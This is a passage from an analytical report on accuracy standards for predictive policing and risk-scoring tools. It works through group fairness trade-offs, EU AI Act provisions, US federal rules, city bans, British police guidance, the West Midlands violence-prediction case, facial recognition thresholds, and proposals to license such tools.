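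A forecast made for one purpose may be used for another. Joh called this the "handoff problem", in which the software produces a prediction and each officer decides what to do with it. An officer may come to treat a neighbourhood as suspicious because it has often appeared on the map, even though developers did not intend this. Ferguson has raised a similar concern that an officer may search someone on weak evidence after learning that a tool has labelled them a prolific offender. If the standard rises with how intrusive the police action is, it therefore has to apply to each use. If a tool has met only the standard for patrols, officers should not be able to cite its output as grounds for a stop.

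### Must the standard hold for every group?

A tool can meet a standard across a city but fall far short of it in one district or for one group. In the Bogotá simulation, a model that looked sound when checked against police records gave one district a fifth of the attention it should have had. An obvious remedy is to require the tool to meet the standard separately in each area and for each ethnic group.

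"Equally accurate" has several meanings, and they conflict when groups have different base rates. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people in group A will commit a violent crime, as will 100 of the 1,000 people in group B. A tool has a precision of 40% and a capture rate of 50% for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will commit a violent crime | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged by the tool | 250 | 125 |
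| Correctly flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 75 |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 18.8% | 8.3% |

A flag means the same thing for both groups, but an innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to receive one. The relationship is exact:

share of innocent people flagged = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × capture rate

If a tool has the same precision and capture rate for two groups with different base rates, it must flag a different share of the innocent people in each group, unless it makes no false alarms or catches nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova, one of the researchers behind the Bogotá simulation, derived this result in 2017 after a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica had correctly reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white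 ones to be labelled high risk. The company that made COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

A minimum standard can allow differences between groups, though, as long as every group meets a floor for precision and a ceiling on the share of innocent people flagged. With a floor of 40% and a ceiling of 10%, group B already passes, but group A passes only if the tool flags fewer people. If precision stayed at 40%, group A's capture rate would have to fall from 50% to about 27%. A shorter list would usually be more precise, so the capture rate would fall by less, but the people left unprotected might well be other members of group A. The ceiling makes sense when a flag leads to a stop or a hostile visit. When a flag leads to an offer of help, a floor on each group's capture rate matters more, because the harm comes from leaving people out.

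A tool that forecasts where crime will happen can be equally accurate across neighbourhoods and still lead to very unequal policing. The Markup (2021) described a study led by one of PredPol's founders, which found that if Indianapolis had used the software, Latino residents would have experienced two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. This could happen even if the forecasts were just as accurate in those neighbourhoods as elsewhere. Whether the extra patrols would have been a benefit or a burden depends on what the officers did there. A regulator could limit the imbalance directly, and a police force can take it into account when planning patrols. The Pittsburgh researchers sent patrols to temporary hot spots as well as to places with a long record of violence, partly for reasons of equity.

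Requiring forecasts to be equally precise in every area could send patrols to the wrong places. Bandyopadhyay, Cabrales and Das (2026) built an economic model in which offenders choose where to commit crime and avoid heavily policed areas. Recorded crime is then a poor guide to where patrols are needed, because a tempting area may be quiet only because police are there. In the model, a fixed police budget does the most good when each area gets patrols in proportion to the value of its opportunities for crime. A force that withdrew patrols from an area because forecasts there kept failing might therefore be removing what had prevented the forecast crimes.

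Biased records can also distort a group-level test. If police arrest members of one group more readily than others for the same conduct, the tool's precision for that group will look higher than it is.

### The case that no accuracy is enough

Some critics would reject forecasts about individuals even if they were nearly always right, and some legislatures have banned certain types. One argument, based on the presumption of innocence, is that people who have done nothing wrong are entitled to be left alone, and predicting that they will do wrong does not change what they have done.

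A puzzle from legal philosophy illustrates this. Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 attack a guard and one stands aside. Camera footage does not show which one stood aside. A court that convicted one of them at random would be right 99% of the time, yet most people think the conviction would be unjust, because nothing connects that prisoner to the attack except that he was in the group. Raising the probability to 99.9% does not seem to make the conviction just.

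But few people would object if the prison questioned all 100. The presumption of innocence is mainly a rule about trial and punishment, and police act on probabilities whenever they patrol a street or follow up a tip. This answers the objection for uses that impose no penalty, but not for the lists in Chicago and Pasco County, which exposed people to harsher charges or harassment.

The other argument is about judging people by what others do. Chicago's first list scored people partly by whether those arrested with them had later been killed. In Pasco County, according to *Five Ethical Challenges*, a person gained points for appearing in five or more crime reports, even as a victim or a witness. London police kept a database called the Gangs Matrix, and before 2019 about 38% of the people in it had a risk score of zero, meaning that police and their partners thought they posed no risk of violence.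 People in the database were more than twice as likely as others to be stopped and searched, although that alone does not prove that being listed was the cause.

Defenders of these forecasts reply that all suspicion generalises from other people. An officer who stops a man for trying car doors at night relies on the fact that most people who do this are thieves. That is true, but the man is trying the doors himself and can stop, whereas nobody can undo a friend's arrest or a cousin's murder. A regulator who accepts this distinction could allow forecasts that use a person's own recent conduct and forbid those that use information about their associates, though this would probably make the forecasts less accurate.

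If predictions about individuals are wrong in principle, the risk grade an officer gives at a domestic abuse call is as objectionable as an algorithm's, and a complete ban would deprive victims of the protection that depends on it. Most opponents of person-based tools do not go that far, so their objection is better understood as an objection to penalties based on predictions.

Police abolitionists object on different grounds. They argue that policing is and always has been a means of controlling minorities, so any tool will serve that end, and a more accurate one will serve it better. Hamid Khan, who directs the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, has called the group "fiercely abolitionist". Test results are irrelevant to this argument because it concerns the police rather than the forecast. It will persuade only people who share its view of policing, and many of those most affected do not. In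 a Gallup poll cited by *Five Ethical Challenges*, 61% of Black Americans wanted the police presence in their area to stay the same and 19% wanted more. But the poll did not cover whether they wanted software to decide where the officers went, and the paper found no published studies of public attitudes to that.

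## What do current laws and official guidance require?

European legislators have partly accepted the objection to forecasts about individuals, and since February 2025 the European Union has banned some of these forecasts, however accurate they are. From December 2027, EU law will require an "appropriate" level of accuracy for most other forecasts about individuals, but it sets almost no requirements for maps that forecast where crime will happen. Federal agencies in the United States and police forces in England and Wales are supposed to test their tools, and whoever runs the test decides what counts as a pass. None of these rules sets a numerical minimum for accuracy, and no American state or city is known to have set one.

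### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. Among other practices, Article 5 bans using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment rests solely on profiling that person or on their personality traits. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate somebody, for instance to predict their behaviour. Under the Act's preamble, characteristics such as nationality, place of residence, debts and type of car cannot justify such a prediction on their own.

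The ban does not apply when police use AI to support a human assessment of whether somebody was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban is limited in scope and leaves much crime forecasting lawful.

The EU AI Act bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, and most of the argument will be about the word "solely". Pasco County's list of likely future offenders would probably be illegal in Europe, since it was not tied to any particular crime under investigation. But a vendor could reply that an arrest record is a verifiable fact, so the list does not rest on profiling alone.

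The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May 2026, include examples of police software that the Commission considers lawful. In one, a child is missing and software searches for suspects among registered sex offenders nearby, using their movements and past offences. The Commission would allow this because past crimes and other verifiable facts support the assessment. In another, police score young detainees on their likelihood of reoffending, which the Commission would allow because the score comes after an arrest based on facts. Durham's HART, which scored people in custody, would probably have been permitted for the same reason, though the EU's AI Act does not bind British police.

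The ban also covers only forecasts of offending. A model that forecasts who will be shot, like the one Heller and colleagues built for Chicago, would be lawful in the EU but subject to stricter rules. Chicago's own list combined likely victims and offenders by scoring people as a possible "party to violence". A police force in the EU could not lawfully predict the shooters that way, but it might keep much the same names on a list of likely victims. It would then matter whether officers used the list to offer protection or to look for offenders.

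The Commission's guidelines do not settle these questions. According to *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, they are non-binding and each case needs its own assessment, so the courts will have the final word. The ban has been enforceable since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, although each country decides to what extent public bodies such as the police can be fined. By early 2026, no authority had announced any action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

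### Maps of likely crime mostly escape

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, list place-based crime predictions among the practices that fall outside the ban. The law firm Freshfields notes one exception in *EU AI Act unpacked 25*, which applies when police use location data to profile a person.

Place-based tools also fall outside the Act's list of "high-risk" uses, which are the only uses subject to its accuracy requirements. For law enforcement, the list includes tools that assess a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim. The European Commission's draft guidelines exclude software that predicts where and when burglaries are likely, as long as it does not link the predictions to identifiable people. The same applies to maps that give neighbourhoods "criminality scores".

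A company could therefore sell PredPol's method to a European police force without declaring its accuracy. The Act also would not require accuracy tests for the forecasting tools that German and Dutch police have tried against burglary.

There is a reasonable case for this, because regulating every map of past burglaries would burden tools that mostly do little harm. The weakness is that the classification depends on the developer's stated purpose, which stays the same even if officers start using a map to justify stops. The draft does classify the software as high-risk if it is also intended to predict which people will commit crimes in the area.

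The same approach would produce odd results for the methods the US Border Patrol uses on drivers. The draft excludes number plate readers that look for particular vehicles, because they concern vehicles rather than people, but it warns that the data could later be used to reconstruct someone's travel. It also excludes software that detects suspicious payments, unless the system combines them with personal data to profile individuals. A programme that flags a driver for an unusual route could therefore be covered or excluded, depending on how it handles the data after the camera reads the plate.

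### What counts as an appropriate level of accuracy

For the person-based tools that the EU allows, Article 15 of the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life. The provider, usually the company that developed the tool, must state the accuracy level and the metrics used in the tool's instructions. Article 9 requires the provider to test the tool before sale against thresholds it has defined in advance, so in effect the provider chooses the minimum standard its tool must meet.

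The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy more broadly than everyday use does, as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. It warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which it treats as only one possible measure. By this definition, a tool that graded no domestic abuse case as high risk could hardly count as accurate, however high its statistical accuracy.

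A provider of the Greater Manchester algorithm for domestic abuse calls could meet the duty to declare accuracy by stating the algorithm's precision and capture rate. But the Act sets no figure for judging whether those levels are appropriate.

The closest thing to a benchmark is a requirement to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Commission's request describes this as the technical capability accepted as good practice, which need not include the latest research. If regulators read it as a relative standard, a new domestic abuse tool that ranked cases less well than most existing questionnaires would be hard to defend. The officers in Manchester also did worse than those questionnaires, but the Act regulates AI systems and sets no standard for officers' judgement. A strict reading could therefore keep out a weak tool even if it was slightly better than the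 officers it was meant to advise.

The accuracy duty clearly covers domestic abuse tools. The European Commission calls them a classic case of assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim. Because they involve profiling, they cannot use the exemption for systems on the high-risk list that do only minor or preparatory work.

Providers of these tools check their own compliance. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as facial recognition currently involve outside assessors. A national authority as independent as a data protection regulator can investigate afterwards. Police must also assess a high-risk tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it. But the EU database lists high-risk law enforcement systems in a closed section, so a journalist or defence lawyer may not be able to look up the accuracy a provider has declared.

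Testing a tool's accuracy for each ethnic group requires data on ethnicity, which European privacy law restricts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, made this testing easier. Companies that build high-risk systems could already process such data to detect bias, and the regulation extended that permission to organisations that use the systems, such as police forces. They may process the data only if it is strictly necessary and no other data would work, and they must delete it afterwards.

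### The technical standard does not exist yet

The EU meant technical standards to define "appropriate". Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission reviews a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Commission's June 2025 request for standards included one on accuracy, due ten weeks later. The request replaced one from 2023, on which work had fallen far behind. The standard is supposed to make providers select, declare and reliably measure their systems' accuracy, taking the risks to people into account. "Where justified", it should also include measures and suitable levels for particular kinds of system, which would allow a numerical accuracy level for, say, tools that predict violence between partners.

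The draft is unlikely to set a minimum level of precision. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it covers the accuracy of AI systems in general, not in any one sector. A standard that has to suit tools for both exam marking and domestic abuse can explain how to report precision, but it can't reasonably set how high precision must be. The work is also late. The German standards body DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives August 2026 as the start of its project on the accuracy part, almost a year after the Commission's deadline. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed no accuracy standard among the major European ones published by July.

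The first AI Act standard appeared that month. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". It concerns quality management, meaning a provider's procedures, documents and lines of responsibility, so a company could follow it perfectly and still produce poor forecasts.

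The duties for high-risk police tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing late standards and the slow appointment of national regulators.

Tools already in use must comply with these duties only if their design changes significantly, or by 2 August 2030 at the latest if public authorities use them. This grace period covers a type of system rather than each copy. If a company sells one police force a risk-scoring tool in November 2027, another force could buy the same unchanged tool in 2029, and neither would have to comply until August 2030. Spain's gender violence tool, VioGén, could likewise continue without complying until August 2030 unless the ministry significantly redesigns it.

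### United States: federal agencies only

The fullest federal statement on crime forecasting is a December 2024 Department of Justice report, which is not binding. President Biden had ordered the report, which covers AI in criminal justice. It includes a chapter on predictive policing, with recommendations, and ends with measures for agencies to take before and after they deploy a system. Seven weeks after its release, President Trump revoked the two executive orders behind it. The report remains available as advice, as do voluntary frameworks such as the one from the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy institute.

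The document adopts a federal definition under which no system is too simple to count as AI. An agency therefore could not have avoided the rules by replacing a neural network with a basic formula, and a simple baseline might have faced the same tests as the software it was being compared with.

Binding federal rules come from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. According to the Department of Justice, the budget office's 2024 memo required impact assessments, testing in real-world contexts, independent evaluation and continued monitoring. In April 2025 the office replaced it with M-25-21, which kept a shorter set of requirements for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on somebody's rights or safety. The memo presumes that certain law enforcement uses are high-impact,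 including risk assessments of individuals.

Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits, data and risks. Afterwards it must monitor performance, train the staff who use the output, keep a human accountable and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would hinder critical operations. The memo sets no minimum level of accuracy, so an agency could test a tool, find that its precision is 1% and still use it.

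The Border Patrol is a federal agency, so M-25-21 applies to it. Whether its plate-scanning programme counts as high-impact may depend on how the words "principal basis" are interpreted. When local police stop a flagged car for speeding, the agency could argue that the traffic offence was the basis for the stop. The driver would answer that nobody would have been watching for speeding without the flag. The driver's account seems more accurate, but the agency first decides whether its own system is high-impact.

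The memo does not cover city police and county sheriffs, who do most American policing. State law adds little. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, concerned decisions about things such as jobs, housing and loans rather than patrols. The closest state rules apply to courts. Since 2019, California has required agencies that use risk scores to decide who stays in jail before trial to validate the scores at least every three years and publish the results. Idaho opened the data behind such scores to public inspection the same year, and defendants there can see how their scores were calculated. Neither state set a minimum level of accuracy. A legislature that wanted to regulate police forecasts could copy both laws with few changes.

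### City bans and what they leave in place

In June 2020 Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to test PredPol, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. Its ordinance covers forecasts about places as well as people. The city council can still approve a technology if it finds, based on peer-reviewed and scientifically validated research, that the technology will protect civil rights and will not perpetuate bias.

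This reverses the usual burden of proof, because police may not use the tool until someone shows that it is sound. A vendor could show that its software predicts crime better than last year's list of high-crime blocks and still fail, because the council has to be satisfied about bias rather than accuracy. Hardly any research could prove that a tool will never perpetuate bias, so the exception may rarely apply.

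New Orleans and Oakland passed their own bans the following winter. Oakland's ordinance bans algorithms that forecast places, times or people at high risk of crime, but exempts software that only maps past crime. An Oakland commander may therefore send cars to the blocks with the most robberies last year, but may not use a program that adjusts the same list for recent robberies. The ban stops the city from buying forecasting software whose methods are secret and from scoring individuals. It will change much less about where officers patrol, because the two methods would often choose similar blocks. Preventing heavy policing in certain neighbourhoods would also require a rule about patrols.

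### England and Wales: test it yourself

The most specific official guidance on measuring accuracy comes from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Its *Validation and verification* (2025) instructs forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, even if it has been tested extensively elsewhere, so a vendor's results from another city are not enough. This is a sound rule, because the ranking of methods changed between Brisbane and Townsville.

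The College also tells forces not to use overall accuracy to judge tools that predict rare events. They should use precision and recall (another name for the capture rate), then decide whether the errors are tolerable by weighing their consequences. A force should accept very few missed cases if one could lead to a death, but it can accept more false alarms if each only means that an extra postcode gets leaflets about burglary. This is the reasoning behind break-even precision without the arithmetic, and two forces could weigh the same errors differently and both follow the guidance.

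The College recommends comparing the output of generative AI, such as a tool that turns interviews into witness statements, with the work of a person who does the job. It does not ask for the same comparison for forecasting tools, although the evidence on hot spots suggests they need it most. A force could report a precision of 5% for a new burglary map without learning that its existing map also reaches 5%.

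Forces should also test the tool separately on groups at risk of bias, including people who are rare in the training data. For example, the College says a model trained on domestic abuse records may not work for female perpetrators or male victims. An ethics body chosen by the force scrutinises the results, and the chief constable must approve deployment. The force should consider bringing in outside experts if the tool is complex or risky. It also completes a transparency report about the algorithm. Police forces don't have to publish these reports, although central government departments must do so for their own tools.

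All this is professional guidance, so a chief constable can depart from it with a good reason. But public bodies also have a legal duty to consider equality in their decisions, and this covers crime forecasting. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied that duty when it ruled against South Wales Police over facial recognition, partly because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not accept the company's secrecy about its training data as an excuse. A force that buys a risk score without checking how it performs for different groups could therefore lose in court, though the judges did not say how large a difference would be too large.

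Parliament has considered going further. In 2022 a House of Lords committee proposed a national body to set minimum scientific standards for police technology, and a compulsory register of the tools in use, but the government declined. In 2025 the Green MP Siân Berry tabled an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have banned police from using AI and profiling to predict who will offend, but the Commons passed the bill without it. Her proposal was wider than the EU's ban, which covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality. It might have covered HART, and it could have raised doubts about the legality of domestic abuse tools that predict whether a particular partner will attack again.

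The table compares the main rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Who is bound | What they must show | Who checks | Is a number set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone selling or using the AI in the EU | Nothing, since accuracy is no defence | National authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | Providers of person-based tools | An appropriate, declared level of accuracy | The provider, then national authorities | No, the provider chooses |
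| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Testing, an impact assessment and monitoring | The agency itself | No |
| Department of Justice report, 2024 | Nobody | Nothing, the report is advice | Nobody | No |
| Santa Cruz ordinance | City police | Validated research on rights and bias | City council | No |
| Oakland ordinance | City police | Nothing, but maps of past crime are exempt | City council | No |
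| College of Policing guidance | Forces in England and Wales, unless they justify departing from it | Precision and recall on the force's own data, and a bias audit | The force's ethics body and chief constable | No |
| Equality duty | British public bodies | Reasonable steps to check for bias | Courts | No |

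## Who should set the standard?

The laws and guidance in force in December 2026 let whoever builds, buys or approves the tool choose how accurate it must be. That choice requires measuring the tool's accuracy and deciding how much error to accept. A tester can measure accuracy by counting how many flagged blocks had a burglary and how many burglaries happened elsewhere. But if one flagged block in twenty had a burglary, more testing will not show whether the one useful visit justifies the nineteen wasted ones. That depends on what burdens a wasted visit imposes, who bears them, and how much burglary matters to the people who live there.

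The two jobs overlap, because a tester has to decide what counts as a hit, and in Plainfield a looser definition made PredPol look far more accurate. The distinction is still useful because a body that is good at one job is often badly placed to do the other.

### The Most Serious Violence tool

The Home Office funded the National Data Analytics Solution, which West Midlands Police led with eight other forces and agencies as partners. The project built a tool called Most Serious Violence to score people already in police records on how likely they were to commit a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within two years.

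West Midlands has an ethics committee of academics, lawyers and other outsiders, and the region's elected police and crime commissioner publishes its papers. In November 2019 the project team told the committee that the tool was nearly ready for use, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019). The only technical review so far had come from inside the organisation delivering the project. The reviewer had not worked on the tool, but the recommendations were about how to tune the model. The team still had to find an independent evaluator.

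Then the team found a flaw in its own code. It had believed that of every 100 people the tool marked as high risk, 54 in the West Midlands and 74 in West Yorkshire would go on to commit such an offence. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2020) records that the team told the committee in July 2020 that the true figure was "significantly lower". Futurism, summarising an investigation by the magazine *WIRED*, puts it below 20 in 100. On that figure, more than 80 of every 100 people on the list would have been there by mistake, when the police expected 46 or 26. Futurism also puts the early figure in the high 70s, but the project's own paper gives 54 and 74.

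After repairing the code, the team broadened what the tool predicted to serious violence of any kind, dropping the requirements that the offence be the person's first and involve a gun or knife. More people commit these offences, so precision rose, though not to the level the team had first reported. The team pointed out that the tool still did better than picking names at random from about 400,000 people, of whom 1.9% would offend. It suggested that how much weight to give this depended on the views of the committee and others who oversee the police, leaving them to judge the error it had measured.

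The team also compared the tool with current practice. West Midlands Police already chose young people for a knife crime programme called Guardian, so the team reconstructed one month's list from past data and checked who later committed serious violence. The last row below is calculated from the other two.

| | People | Committed serious violence within two years | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the Guardian list | 65 | 24 | 37% |
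| On the Guardian list and flagged by the tool | 29 | 13 | 45% |
| On the Guardian list but not flagged | 36 | 11 | 31% |

The tool seems to improve the list, but the numbers are so small that the gap between 45% and 31% could easily be due to chance, and the team called the results preliminary. A police force that concentrated on the 29 would also have dropped 11 of the 24 people who went on to be violent.

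The committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project. Its reasons, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020), included that nobody had explained why the tool was accurate enough or how it would improve on existing decisions. A member had asked why the accuracy was sufficient, and Superintendent Nick Dale, who presented the project, had replied that the team compared the tool's precision with that of the force's own decisions. That comparison does not show whether either the tool or the force is right often enough to justify a police visit to a teenager. The project had paused the tool by November 2021, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022), and the forces later gave it up.

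The committee did the second job well but could not have done the first. It learned of the flaw only because the team was honest about it. At the July meeting it considered eight projects in two and a half hours, or under 20 minutes each. Yet its members asked good questions. One member, shown a different model that mapped knife crime, asked whether the police could already have seen which areas were risky. That is the same test as comparing software with last year's list.

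The committee also had little power. One member had earlier wanted any ethics framework to be "with teeth", but meant only that the police should commit to answering its recommendations openly, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020). A chief constable could answer and go ahead anyway. The committee's advice prevailed, but the tool's accuracy had already collapsed, so the case does not show what would have happened if the 54 and 74 figures had been true. More forces are nonetheless adopting the model. Elworthy's *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* (2026) reported in November that Cambridgeshire is getting a panel of independent experts to scrutinise police AI.

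### Facial recognition, where police choose the cut-off

A national laboratory has taken over measuring the accuracy of facial recognition software. The software compares two faces and scores their similarity from 0 to 1, and police ignore pairs that score below their alert cut-off. The UK Parliament's science office, POST, reports that London's police used a cut-off of 0.6 for live cameras in 2024–25. Of 2,077 alerts, 2,067 were right, a precision of 99.5%.

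The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, recommends a facial recognition match threshold of 0.64, and the Home Office has adopted it, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Police may still choose a lower threshold without asking a court. The laboratory's recommendation goes beyond measurement because it implies a view on how many false matches are tolerable.

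Police forces used this freedom in 2024 with a different system, which compares a suspect's picture with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Wilding and Boffey reported the case in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, written for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian* in December 2025. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the laboratory had found more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the cut-off for a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the change the following month.

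The police had an argument for keeping their cut-off. With it, the system found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person's photograph was in the database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator and an investigating officer check every match, and police treat a match as a lead, not as evidence. At about 25,000 searches a month, the stricter cut-off would have left roughly 10,000 more searches without a candidate. But the fall from 56% to 14% in searches that returned a candidate does not show how many of the lost candidates were the right person. If most were strangers who looked similar, the looser cut-off mainly gave police more false matches to check. At certain settings the system wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women, and the people who faced that extra risk had no part in the decision.

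Ministers learned of the bias in the police facial recognition system in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The public did not see the report until December 2025. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that the office, which enforces data protection law, had heard about the bias only the week before. The laboratory measured the system independently of the police, but the Home Office, which provides the system, had commissioned the test, as a second answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* explains. Independent testing therefore protects the public only if the body that commissions the test does not control when the results are published.

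Police sometimes prefer a strict cut-off. A false face match takes up a few minutes of an operator's time, while a wrong high-risk grade in a domestic abuse case uses up scarce protection, which may be one reason some forces grade so few cases as high risk. In both cases the force is likely to give more weight to its own time and resources than to the harm to the people it flags or misses. This is the main reason a chief, however conscientious, should not set the standard alone.

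The government plans a law that would require police technologies to pass independent tests for bias, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November. A new watchdog would advise on standards and could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Ministers would write the code of practice in consultation with the watchdog. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked who will decide whether each technology works and is acceptable. He wants Parliament to be able to add other technologies later. It may have to do so for crime forecasts, since the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) concerns biometrics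 and similar surveillance, which do not include burglary maps.

Laboratories will find crime forecasts harder to test than face-matching systems. The National Physical Laboratory can test a face-matching system because it knows who is in each photograph, and the result should hold roughly wherever police use similar pictures. Nobody holds a set of crimes with known answers that would work for both Brisbane and Townsville. A laboratory could write the test and check that a force had run it properly, but it could not certify the software once for the whole country.

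### What happens when buyers cannot judge

Wheeler thinks the market works badly for predictive software, which is a reason for governments not to rely on police forces to stop buying tools that fail. The argument comes from economists' work on used cars. If buyers cannot tell a sound car from a "lemon", sellers of lemons can always underbid sellers of good cars, and eventually only lemons are left. Wheeler expects the same with predictive software wherever buyers have no easy way to evaluate it. Most customers cannot check a vendor's claim that its model is the "most accurate" available.

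Wheeler's examples only partly fit the theory. He mentions a $900,000 early intervention system for police that nobody had evaluated, but prices should fall in a market full of lemons. Buyers who cannot judge quality may be treating a high price as a sign of it. Whether prices are high or low, good products gain no advantage, so vendors have little reason to improve their forecasts. Wheeler also sells consulting services to people who want models evaluated, though his remedy costs a force little.

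A police force buying a forecasting tool should give each vendor one year of local crime data, ask for forecasts of the next year, and score them itself. Published research and contests help, but Wheeler insists on a local test because a model that is accurate in one state may fail in another. A force that ran this test would not need to trust the vendor or wait for a regulator.

Small forces would have the most trouble testing these tools themselves. According to the same 2019 briefing on the Most Serious Violence tool, British forces, including some of the largest, arguably lacked the technical ability to use their own data well. A small American department may have no analyst at all. It also has few crimes to test on, so a sound test may take years, whoever does the scoring. A large buyer can do much more testing. The Home Office chose the algorithm for its new national face-matching service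 partly by running the bidders' products in its own test environment. Small forces could pool their money and do the same, provided the shared tester scored the software on each member's crimes separately.

PoliceAI, launched in June 2026, is the obvious shared tester for England and Wales, but it is also meant to develop, pilot and spread AI across policing (Walker-Smith, 2026). It will therefore find it awkward to report that a tool it has promoted does no better than a spreadsheet. The government could avoid this conflict by giving the testing to a body with no stake in adoption.

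### Licensing forecasts like drugs

Drug companies may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has weighed its benefits against its harms. At the National Academies workshop, Elizabeth Joh, the law professor who described the "handoff problem", noted that police technologies can also harm people, families and communities, yet usually nobody weighs their benefits and harms before officers use them. She warned against trying them out on the public. Renée Cummings of the University of Virginia went further and suggested an institution like the US Food and Drug Administration for data science and AI. In Britain, *Demand Limits on Police AI*, by the campaign group Liberty, asks for something similar, with compulsory independent testing before use and a regulator that can enforce the result.

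Licensing would require vendors to show that their forecasts work, whereas at present residents, journalists or inspectors general have to show that they don't. It would also address Wheeler's problem, because inexpert buyers would know that somebody competent had checked the forecasts. Just as a drug licence covers particular conditions and doses, a forecasting licence could cover particular uses, such as planning patrols but not stopping people.

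The analogy with medicines is imperfect. A medicine does much the same thing in Ohio as in Oregon, but a forecasting method may not. Developers also keep retraining their software, while a drug's formula stays fixed after approval. Chicago's police were on the fifth version of their heat list when RAND published its study of the first. A regulator would have to license a specific version and require a new test after each significant change.

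Benefit is also harder to prove for forecasting tools than for drugs. Drug companies can recruit thousands of patients, but a trial like Philadelphia's is limited by the number of police districts. Regulators sometimes approve a medicine because it lowers blood pressure, before they know whether it prevents heart attacks. Accuracy could be used in the same way to judge forecasts, with the same risk that the substitute measure improves without improving the real outcome.

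A national licence might also make a weak tool look better than it is. A police chief could cite it to a worried council and skip the local test. A judge could accept it as proof of reliability, as with a drug dog's certificate. Officers could also use a map licensed for patrols as a reason to search somebody, much as doctors prescribe medicines for conditions the regulator never considered. But a doctor has a duty to the patient, who can refuse the medicine, while people on a police list usually haven't been asked for their consent.

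These objections are weaker if the licence is only a minimum requirement, expires after a few years, and leaves each force to test the tool on its own crimes than if it removes the need for further checks. The most serious practical objection is that fully reviewing every hot-spot map would take far too much work. A regulator could exempt simple maps that only guide patrols and focus on tools that give individuals risk scores.

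### Councils, parliaments and courts

Unlike the bodies described so far, a city council can claim to speak for the people who live with the errors, and it controls the budget. Santa Cruz shows that councillors can insist on evidence before police use a tool. But councillors rarely have anyone to check what a vendor tells them, and a council that helped build a tool is in no position to judge it. In Bristol, the council and the police together launched a database in 2016 that came to hold records on close to half a million residents, including housing status, mental health and teenage pregnancies. Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, report that few of those residents knew about it for many years.

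Elected police commissioners have the mandate in England and Wales, though the government announced in November 2025 that it would abolish them. Their national association, the APCC, concluded that the face-matching system had gone into use without adequate safeguards, but it did so after the report came out, when the forces had already been using the system for years.

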